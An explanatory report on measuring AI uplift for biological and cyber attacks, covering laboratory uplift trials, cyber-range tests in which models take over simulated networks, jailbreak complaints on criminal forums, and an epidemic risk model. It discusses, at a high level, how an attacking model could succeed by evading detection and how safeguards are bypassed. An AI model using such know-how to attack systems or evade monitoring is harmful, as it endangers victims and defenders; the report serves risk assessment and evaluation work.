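The model adds one successful attack every 250 years in the first world and more than one every two years in the second. A list of successful attacks isn't enough to distinguish the two worlds, however long it is, but a complete list of attempts would be. Over 50 years, it would contain about five attempts in the first world and 300 in the second. Neither list would show whether more people would try once the attack became easier.

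Forecasters handle this gap differently. Righetti estimates the risk under existing barriers and then changes the inputs that AI might affect, while Anterola and colleagues give no figure for the yearly number of biological attacks.

Watching for attacks after a model's release would be far too slow a way to detect a moderate change in risk. If AI doubled the risk of an attack from 0.6 to 1.2 percent a year, the chance of a decade without one would fall only from 94 to 89 percent. An uplift study can show sooner whether AI makes a difficult step in an attack easier.

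## Uplift studies in biology

An uplift study works much like a drug trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the AI model, so a large enough gap between the two groups' results is probably due to the model and not to talent or effort. Most such studies in biology, including RAND's 2023 exercise, have scored written plans or answers, and only a few have had participants do laboratory work.

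### Choosing the people, the task and the safeguards

The result of an uplift study depends heavily on whom the researchers recruit and what they let the control group use. If the control group can read the AI summaries at the top of search results, it has AI help too, and the study will understate the uplift.

The task should resemble a dangerous one without being dangerous, and it should be neither too easy nor too hard. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recommends a task that very few people can finish without AI, because a control group that mostly succeeds leaves little room for improvement. But if almost everyone fails even with AI, the trial may miss a real benefit. The paper also recommends splitting the task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed an earlier one, which helps show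 where the model makes a difference.

Researchers can leave the model's safeguards on, as RAND did, or remove them, as Anthropic did in 2025. A company can't argue that it doesn't need safeguards by citing a trial in which they were on.

Researchers also need to set the time limit and define success in advance. If they choose the outcome afterwards, they can usually find some comparison that looks impressive. They also need to keep the judges from knowing who used AI.

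### Eight weeks at the bench

The largest laboratory trial so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The research non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76 of them worked with only the internet and 77 with the internet and AI models. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions, and participants received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing.

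Together, the five tasks used low-risk materials to model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items, and could try as often as they liked. Active Site blocked email and messaging, and the scientists who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

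The AI group could use the best mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including o3, the Gemini 2.5 series and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the study ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. The filters that normally block dangerous biological requests were off.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for the separate tasks:

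| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only the result for growing cells came close to statistical significance. If AI made no difference, chance would favour the AI group by at least this much about 6 percent of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was a little wider (80 percent against 63 percent) and was statistically significant. This is suggestive, but comparing only the people who stayed loses some of the protection of random assignment. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance that at least one would show a difference by luck.

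### What the trial could have detected

The main comparison depends on the nine people who succeeded, five of them in the control group. Given those five, the AI group would have needed at least 13 successes, or 17 percent of its members, for a significant result. This threshold comes from Fisher's exact test, which the researchers chose before they learned who was in which group. The test calculates how often the AI group would get at least that many of the successes if they were distributed at random among all participants.

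Now suppose that AI really raised the completion rate by ten percentage points, from 6.6 to 16.6 percent. The AI group would then have slightly fewer than 13 successes on average, so the trial would find the effect only about half the time. The chance of finding a real effect is called the trial's power. Allowing for luck in both groups, the power for different effects is roughly:

| True completion rate with AI | Rise over 6.6% | Chance of a significant result |
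|---|---|---|
| 12% | 5 points | 20% |
| 17% | 10 points | 50% |
| 22% | 15 points | 80% |
| 27% | 20 points | 95% |

Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial's power was somewhat higher, at 36 percent if AI doubled the odds of success, which would mean a completion rate of about 12 percent, and 73 percent if AI tripled them. Even by those figures, the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds.

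The researchers had planned for a much larger effect. They expected 19 percent of the control group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish, and at those rates about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect the difference. Outside forecasters also expected more success than there was. Assembling DNA and producing the virus proved much harder than the pilot tests had suggested.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two completion rates is 0.24 to 2.62. The models may have cut the completion rate by about three-quarters, raised it to about 17 percent, or done anything in between. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned large numbers of novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out an effect that would worry a security agency. If 100 people with harmful intent attempted comparable work each year, a ten-percentage-point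 rise would increase the number who succeed from about seven to 17. A trial would need about 145 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of that size, and about 450 per group for a five-point rise.

### Progress short of completion

Recording how far each participant got is a cheaper way to learn more from the same people. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed each step, except the last step of assembling DNA. The AI group also finished growing cells about six days sooner.

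The result of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a few capable people can put their group ahead at every step. A statistical model that accounts for this gave a probability of 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. Active Site had also registered a halfway mark for each task before the trial, and the AI group did better on all of them except the one for producing a virus.

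Another analysis, which the researchers added after the trial, combined all five tasks. It estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The most likely reading of the whole trial is that AI helped modestly, although the range includes no benefit.

The partial progress matters because an attacker does not have to stop after eight weeks. Someone who gets further in that time may finish in twelve weeks or get stuck at the next difficult step, and the trial can't show which. It also can't show how often a real attacker would succeed, because Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into a single project.

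### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues had earlier run a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and gave them a routine three-day task with bacteria. Five could use only the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT o1, which predates the Active Site trial.

On the first attempt, one person in the control group and three in the AI group finished. After a second attempt, the AI group's total rose to four. The control group's total is less clear, because the paper reports it as three of five, but only one more person succeeded, which would make two.

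If the model had no effect, the AI group would still have a lead at least as large as the first one about a quarter of the time, by chance. With five people per group, even a gap of three successes isn't statistically significant. The staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised both groups' results and may have hidden some of the difference.

The pilot was more useful for what the researchers observed. In an early version, a model that could see and speak often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The model in the final version seemed to avoid this mistake, but reading its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like theirs should concentrate on describing how people use AI instead of pursuing statistical significance. That is sensible for a study of ten people, and such observations can help developers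 decide where to put safeguards. But an analyst who wants to know how many more people would succeed with AI still needs to count successes in a larger group.

### A large effect on screen

Researchers have found much clearer uplift for work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave questions from eight sets of biology tests to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. With AI, their accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper describes the novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold.

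Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert results. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten people without a science background answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI, which means much of the result depends on a very small group. The study's other 47 participants could program, and each typically did one coding or long-form task.

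On most of the tests, the best model working alone did even better. In one molecular biology test, the models alone averaged 49 percent and the novices using them averaged 25 percent. The novices apparently rejected good answers or failed to ask for them. AI helped on every set of tasks except one, a virology design problem for which everyone had received the key scientific paper. This suggests that much of the models' value on the other tasks came from finding the right information.

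These models had their ordinary safeguards on, and about 90 percent of the participants who used AI showed no sign of trouble with them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards barely hinder misuse, but this slightly overstates their evidence, because many examination questions may not have looked dangerous enough to trigger the filters, and participants may not have mentioned every refusal. The evidence does show that safeguards aimed at plainly harmful requests can leave much general biological help available.

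### Why bench work is harder to help with

The age of the models can't explain the difference between the two results, because both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. One common explanation is that bench work requires tacit knowledge. A healthy cell culture may look slightly different from a dying one, and somebody who has seen both can tell them apart at a glance, but a written description may not be enough for a beginner.

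Kathleen Vogel, who was on the Active Site trial's advisory board, and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley developed this argument from the history of biological weapons programmes. In their accounts, even well-funded state laboratories struggled to repeat work from written instructions and often needed people who had done it before. If that is generally true, a chatbot removes only part of the barrier. Zhang and colleagues draw on Ouagrham-Gormley's work but think AI may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge as well as that of expertise. Their tests can't settle this, because nobody in the study had to carry out an experiment.

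Critics answer that beginners need less of this skill than they used to, because companies sell kits for procedures that scientists once did by hand and machines do more of the measuring. Brent and McKelvey, who object to developers' reliance on tacit knowledge in safety assessments, take this side. The Active Site trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells from internet sources alone, although the researchers had expected this to be difficult because it requires sterile technique and a trained eye. But more than four in five participants failed to assemble DNA, even though they had commercial kits and automated instruments for the later tasks.

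The failures at assembling DNA may have had little to do with tacit knowledge. The models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, so people with AI ordered their first supplies sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. A more accurate model could fix that even if people's manual skills stayed the same.

The participants' habits also point to more than one cause. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that video can teach some things that text can't. Two in five participants with AI access never uploaded a picture to the model. Heavier AI users did no better at growing cells, so telling people to use it more would probably not have been enough.

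Some of these obstacles have already changed. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* reported that GPT-5 had made a DNA-assembly procedure 79 times more efficient. The result shows that a model can improve a laboratory method, but not that a novice could carry out the method.

Automation could eventually reduce the need for manual laboratory skill. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for a robot and laboratory instruments, but people still designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged the results. An attacker would also need access to such equipment, so laboratory robots would help somebody at a well-equipped institute long before they helped somebody in a garage.

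### Tests of experts and current models

By December 2026 the models in these trials were well out of date. Anthropic had gone from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4. The Active Site result is still a useful baseline for what novices can do with the internet, but it is a poor estimate of what they could do with today's models.

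Developers have meanwhile turned to experts. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. The company therefore no longer needs a novice trial to justify its safeguards.

In one planning exercise that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctoral training scored 0.64 on average with a model and 0.37 with only the internet. The gain is substantial, but the exercise again tested planning rather than laboratory work. There still seem to be no controlled trials of experts working in the laboratory. Such trials would be harder to run than novice trials because experts are difficult to recruit and researchers would have to define success at work that nobody has done before.

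In November 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 with teams of specialists, who had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either rare-earth elements or viruses that infect bacteria. According to passages of Anthropic's report quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate in the same kind of test for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 believed they could not have finished in time without the model. Yet no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it often exaggerated how new an idea was and cited research that was only loosely relevant. Anthropic concluded that it remained below the threshold for novel weapons.

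The figures of 15 days and 27 participants rest on judgements about what would have happened without AI, which people are not very good at making. Over the weeks of the Active Site trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. A control group of specialists without the model would be slower and more expensive to arrange, but would provide a real comparison. The feasibility scores are more informative about the final product, although Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not explained how high a result must be to cross the threshold. After the previous release, MCNAIR had asked the company to enlarge its tests with people, develop new ones with outside organisations and commission independent assessments.

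Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone but has strong biology safeguards, so most customers cannot get the biological help that the testers of Mythos had. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The tests therefore indicate what an approved user, or somebody who got past Fable's safeguards, could do.

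Full laboratory trials can't keep up with this pace of releases. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site study, writes in an essay for the evaluation group METR that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. He proposes holding such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests developers run before each release are reliable. If a trial found a problem, developers could then tighten their safeguards, except on open-weight models, which they can't withdraw.

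Righetti gives the example of a future trial that finds a rise of 15 percentage points, and thinks the 2025 baseline would make that result easier to interpret. Fifteen points is also about the smallest rise that a new trial with the same number of people and the same control rate could reliably detect.

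## Uplift and attack data in cybersecurity

Biological attacks almost never happen, so forecasters have to use laboratory trials as a substitute. Forecasters of cyberattacks can also study the attacks themselves. In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime, or about 98 an hour, according to figures that Anterola and colleagues cite. At that rate, the FBI receives as many complaints in three hours as the Maryland database records unconventional terrorist attacks and attempted attacks over 34 years, although most of the complaints concern much smaller harms.

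Most cyber attackers want money or work for a state, and terrorists have so far played almost no part. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to let them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. A forecaster can therefore spend less time on intent and more on how many attacks there will be and how well they will work.

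Frequent attacks also make a change in risk easier to notice. If a country normally has 1,000 independent incidents a month, chance alone will usually move the count by about 30 either way, so a month with 1,200 would stand out. Real counts vary more than this because incidents come in campaigns and a new reporting rule can suddenly raise the total. But a doubling of the risk should still show up within a few months, whereas the same change in the risk of a biological attack could go unnoticed for decades.

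### More attempts or more damage

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. It splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year, and the chance of success into a chance for each stage of an attack. Experts provide estimates where data are missing.

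Suppose 200 gangs each attack 50 companies a year. They succeed 2 percent of the time, and each success does $500,000 of damage. The expected harm is:

200 × 50 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $100 million a year

AI could change this in several ways:

| | Attempts | Chance of success | Average damage | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10,000 | 2% | $500,000 | $100 million |
| AI triples the attempts | 30,000 | 2% | $500,000 | $300 million |
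| AI doubles the success rate | 10,000 | 4% | $500,000 | $200 million |
| AI adds 20,000 crude attempts | 30,000 | 1% | $367,000 | $110 million |

In the last row, only 0.5 percent of the extra attempts succeed, and each success does $100,000 of damage. Attempts have tripled, as in the second row, but the added harm is $10 million instead of $200 million. In the third row, a defender who counted only attempts would see no change, although the damage has doubled.

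Anterola and colleagues calculate the harm from each type of attack separately, then add up the results. Their benchmark is $1 billion of damage, a trigger in California's AI safety law. They calculate that the extra harm from a model like Claude Mythos Preview would stay below this only if its developer cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public release would give them. They present these numbers as an illustration, but the numbers imply a forecast that public release would add about $67 billion of harm a year ($1 billion ÷ 0.015).

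The law concerns a single incident, not a year's total, so the benchmark is rough. Even so, a dollar figure is useful because it can be checked against actual losses. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly losses then show no effect, its builders know they have to review it.

### What the loss estimates count

Checking such a forecast requires knowing how much damage cyberattacks already do. The $67 billion rests on a worldwide baseline of about $500 billion a year, from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026). The FBI's total for 2024 is $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that baseline.

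The FBI's figure is the total loss that people reported to it, an average of about $19,300 per complaint. It leaves out victims who never complained, including most of those outside the United States, so it is best treated as a lower bound.

The $500 billion estimate follows a review of 27 earlier ones. It combines global spending on cybersecurity with worldwide extrapolations from two surveys, one of British businesses and one of American individuals. The total covers direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and the cost of defence, but not stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations. The 90 percent interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Since the two figures cover different places and costs, one can't conclude that victims report only one dollar in thirty.

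Counting defence spending as harm can mislead someone who wants to know how well attackers are doing. If companies react to AI by spending another $50 billion on security, and this stops every additional attack, the measured harm rises by $50 billion. The spending is a cost of the threat, but the attackers have gained nothing.

An extra $67 billion would be hard to detect in the global estimate because it is only 13 percent of the central figure and the interval is far wider. Repeating the same survey every year would work better because its errors would partly cancel in year-to-year comparisons. The FBI's yearly totals have this advantage, although publicity about AI could also raise them by persuading more victims to complain.

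### Attacks on simulated networks

Anterola and colleagues get evidence about the chance of success from a cyber range, a simulated computer network for a person or an AI model to attack. The range, called The Last Ones and described by Folkerts and colleagues in 2026, belongs to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. An attack on its imaginary company takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. Researchers can also measure partial progress, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones.

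Models improved quickly on this test. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 11 in November 2025, and its successor, Opus 4.6, completed 16 in February 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish the test, in three of its ten attempts. The attempts varied widely, since the seven unfinished ones must have averaged about 18 steps. According to AISI, a later version finished in six of ten attempts.

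Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent, and six with a rate from 26 to 88 percent, so chance could explain the difference between the two versions. The later version also finished a second range, on which the first had failed, and this is better evidence of improvement.

The rate also depends on how much computing the testers allow, so a model that always fails at one limit may succeed at a higher one. Folkerts and colleagues found that raising a model's allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models process, improved results by up to 59 percent, and they saw no sign that the gains were leveling off.

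By December the range was too easy, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models took over this network in all of their completed runs, but an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never managed it. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

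### What the ranges leave out

In The Last Ones, the attacker starts with access to the network. In both ranges, nobody is watching for intruders. A model attacking The Last Ones is also not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. Suppose an attack takes 100 actions, and each has a 3 percent chance of alerting somebody who stops it. The chance of finishing is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, even if the model makes no technical mistakes. If the chance of an alert falls to 0.5 percent per action, the chance of finishing rises to about 61 percent. So a model could become much more dangerous by learning to avoid detection, and its score on an undefended range would not change.

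The lack of defenders in tests makes little difference for some victims, because many small organisations have nobody monitoring their networks either. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. To turn this into a forecast, an analyst would need to know how many such networks exist and how often attackers gain initial access to them. The British government similarly notes in *When AI leaves the lab* that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of how models perform in practice.

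Tests on a cyber range also end before the point where a criminal would make any money. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, argue that technical skill matters less to most cybercrime businesses than administration, dealing with customers and getting the money out without being caught. A gang that can handle only ten victims a month gains little from breaking into a hundred networks, except that it can choose the ten richest. In that case, AI would raise the damage per successful attack more than the number of paying victims.

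Spies and saboteurs can use access to a system without selling anything, so an analyst shouldn't assume that a limit on criminals' profits also limits states.

### Controlled trials of human attackers

Ranges show what a model can do alone, but many attackers are people who use a model for part of the work. Few randomised trials have studied such people. The main one is RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, half of them with AI tools, attempted challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. RAND wanted to know how much AI helps less skilled attackers, and whether the benefit depends on how much they already know.

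The second question is difficult to answer with so few people. If half of the control group solves a challenge, a trial with about 78 people per group has an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of around 22 percentage points. Among only the least skilled third of participants, the rise has to be about 36 points for the same chance of detection. Combining results from several challenges helps, but less than recruiting more people would, because people who do well on one challenge often do well on others.

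The trial also ended before Mythos Preview appeared. Once a model can complete a whole attack on its own, a person with no skills may succeed about as often as the model does alone, as long as they can get it to try. A trial would then be more useful for learning what skilled people and AI can do together that neither could do alone.

### The Mythos Preview review

Because Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous, it at first gave access only to selected organisations, which used the model to secure their own software. Sceptics suspected that the danger was exaggerated, partly because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which seemed about as capable, without catastrophe. In June the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen tests into a single index and treats finding a flaw in software separately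 from developing a way to exploit it.

On exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked alike partly because some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because the older tests were so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

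The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 major organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262 percent above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, so an older model with the same budget might have found many of them. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had already used several AI tools before they tried it.

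Epoch AI also forecast that if such abilities became widely available, companies would probably have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

### Vulnerabilities and incidents in autumn 2026

Vulnerability discovery has sped up. In early November, Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Counts of fixed vulnerabilities don't measure attempted or successful attacks, since defenders may have found the flaws first.

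Officials added that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with discovery. Even if attackers did start using more flaws, the number of attacks might not change. If attackers use 1 percent of known flaws, and the number of known flaws doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, the number in use doubles from 500 to 1,000, but attackers could be spreading the same number of attacks over more flaws.

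Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes attackers combining software for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency found that none of the weaknesses exploited were new and that the tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but they were easy to detect, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

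The NCSC published no count, so one can't tell how much of the rise consisted of failed attempts. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks did succeed, disabling systems or giving intruders a foothold. An AI hacking tool was also reportedly behind an October breach at the European Commission.

According to Martin, the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use the tool Artex. The warning shows who is making attempts but not how often they succeed, and none of these sources gives a total for the damage.

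Even a reliable count of attacks involving AI would not measure uplift. If a country has 1,000 attacks a month, and attackers start using AI for 400 of them, nothing has changed for the victims unless those 400 succeed more often or do more damage. Murray and colleagues noted in 2025 that there was too little data on harm directly linked to AI to test risk models properly. Investigators could help by recording, for every attack, whether it used AI, whether it succeeded and how much damage it did.

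### Why criminal forums looked quieter

Hughes and colleagues reached a much calmer conclusion than the autumn warnings. They searched a large archive of underground forums for discussions of AI from after ChatGPT's release and read several thousand of them closely. They found no evidence that AI had caused major structural disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime by mid-2026. Skilled users saved some time on ordinary programming, while beginners mostly did better with ready-made scripts than with AI. AI had more effect on spam websites, social media bots and romance scams.

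Developers' safeguards seemed to help. From late 2024, forum users complained that ways around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or weeks. Many who finished a project with AI complained that they couldn't make money from it.

The study's data end on 10 July, about two months before the rise that the NCSC reported. Because the study covers forums that anyone can join, it also reveals little about closed criminal groups or states. The researchers reply that if AI tools were working well, somebody would probably be selling them on the forums. That argument is fair for ordinary criminals but weak for intelligence services, which have no reason to advertise.

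Its explanation may also fit what happened next. If beginners prefer ready-made tools to writing programs with a chatbot, AI should spread among them once somebody packages it into a tool, and the software that the NCSC described is such a package. Open models had also improved. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on a set of 70 narrow tasks. So by September, attackers could probably run models on their own machines that were about as good at such tasks as the best ones from the spring.

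If so, Epoch AI was right to worry about wide availability, although the attacks the NCSC saw relied on old weaknesses and didn't need the advanced exploitation skills that set Mythos Preview apart. An evaluator who watched only for new kinds of attack would have missed the change.

The next official forecast will be harder to judge. In November the head of the NCSC predicted AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026). A failed attack on a power company next month might be enough to fulfil that prediction, or a blackout might be necessary. Until the agency specifies whether it means attempts, successful intrusions or disruption, two people could look at the same incidents in November 2028 and disagree about whether the forecast came true.

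## From test results to a probability of attack

A laboratory trial can show whether AI helps more people make a virus, but a government also needs to know how many more epidemics to expect. Righetti's 2025 model, the most detailed public attempt to estimate this, gives the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone actor, which here includes groups of up to five people. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

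### Six inputs and where they come from

The model multiplies six numbers: how many people there are, how many of them could make a virus in a laboratory, how many could do so in practice without being stopped, how many would try in a given year, how often a release would grow into an epidemic, and how many people it would kill. Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else who could afford the equipment.

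The number of people is one of the more reliable inputs. It comes from American statistics on degrees and household wealth, scaled up to the world.

Laboratory success, the share of would-be attackers who could make a known virus about as complex as influenza if they had a working laboratory and no police to worry about, is much harder to estimate. Righetti found only one earlier published estimate, so this input depends mostly on expert judgement. Terrorism data help with one part of it, how long attackers keep going. Righetti used past bomb plots and records of how lone terrorists prepared to estimate that, of those who put in at least a month, 32 percent last three months, 16 percent last six and 8 percent last a year. He roughly checked these figures against how long people stick to diets and gym memberships.

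The experts he surveyed thought a STEM graduate would have a 0.8 percent chance of success after three months, 3.5 percent after six and 7 percent after a year. Since 16 percent of attackers stop between three and six months, 8 percent between six and twelve, and 8 percent continue for longer, the overall success rate is about:

0.16 × 0.8% + 0.08 × 3.5% + 0.08 × 7% ≈ 1%

More than half of the successes come from the 8 percent who last a year. Most novices give up within months, so an AI model would have to speed up their work a great deal to improve their chances of success.

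Operational success is the chance that somebody who could make the virus in a good laboratory could also get the materials, set up their own laboratory, avoid the police and release the virus. Righetti estimated this from reference classes. In the Maryland database of unconventional terrorism, 10 of the 48 individuals who sought a biological agent obtained one, or 21 percent. He also looked at crimes unrelated to biology. Two of 32 plots to assassinate American presidents since the Second World War injured their target, which he treated as a lower bound, and 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded, which he treated as an upper bound. He then adjusted the estimates upwards, because people who can make a virus are probably better than the average terrorist at everything else.

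The evidence is weakest for how often people would attempt an attack. Righetti searched past cases for attackers who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they had been able to make one. He found about two in thirty years, which he converted to 0.01 attempts a year per million STEM graduates. If attempts are instead as common as known attempts to assassinate American presidents, the figure is about 0.1. He settled on 0.03, roughly the geometric mean of the two. For biologists he chose a rate ten times as high, since they are more likely to think of such an attack and to expect it to work. All these rates could be too low if some plots went unreported.

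The estimated chance of escalation rests almost entirely on judgement, informed partly by private conversations with experts. Righetti puts the chance that at least one known virus design could cause an epidemic at 40 percent, the chance that the attacker picks such a design at 50 percent, and the chance that it then spreads at 80 percent. The product is 16 percent, which he rounds to 20. Survey respondents split into two camps on whether such a design exists, so the 40 percent is a compromise that few of them would hold. Whether one exists is also the same for every attacker. If no known design could cause an epidemic, nearly all of the risk in the model disappears, and if one could, the risk is about twice the central estimate.

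The reference class for the number of deaths is natural epidemics. The average is 2.5 million deaths, with a 90 percent interval from 100,000 to 10 million.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts a year per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
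| Successful releases per 10,000 years | 59 | 16 | 5 |

The last row is the product of the rows above it and totals about 79 releases in 10,000 years. If a fifth of them grow into epidemics, the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.16 percent. Biologists account for nearly three-quarters of that chance, although other people in the model outnumber them by more than a thousand to one.

### Adding AI to the model

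Righetti's main AI scenario begins with two test results, neither of which had occurred when he wrote. In a three-month laboratory trial, AI raises the share of STEM graduates who can make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points. In a planning exercise like RAND's, plans written with AI get a satisfactory score on average.

In response, he raises laboratory success from 1 to 11 percent for STEM graduates, from 20 to 40 percent for biologists and from 0.1 to 1 percent for everyone else. He also doubles the rate at which the two less expert groups try, reasoning that more people will attempt something they expect to work. Successful releases rise to about 564 in 10,000 years, and the yearly chance of an epidemic to 1.1 percent. STEM graduates now account for about 60 percent of the risk and biologists for about 20 percent.

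Operational success stays the same, which is odd in a scenario where AI has become good at planning attacks. Righetti argues that two changes cancel out. Once AI lets less capable people make a virus, those who get that far will on average be worse at the practical side, but the AI's planning help makes up for it. This is plausible, but it means the second test result has no visible effect on the answer.

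The report is also inconsistent about this input. The detailed table gives 65 percent for biologists and 26 percent for the others, while the text mentions 50 percent for novices. The summary table gives 67 and 33 percent, labeled as the shares who would be caught, but the calculation uses them as the shares who succeed. With those numbers, the yearly chance is 0.17 percent without AI and 1.4 percent with it.

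### Products, medians and averages

Righetti's own results are 0.15 percent without AI and 1.05 percent with it. They differ from the products above because those use only the central value of each input. Righetti gave each input a range, had a computer draw a value from every range 100,000 times, and took the median of the results.

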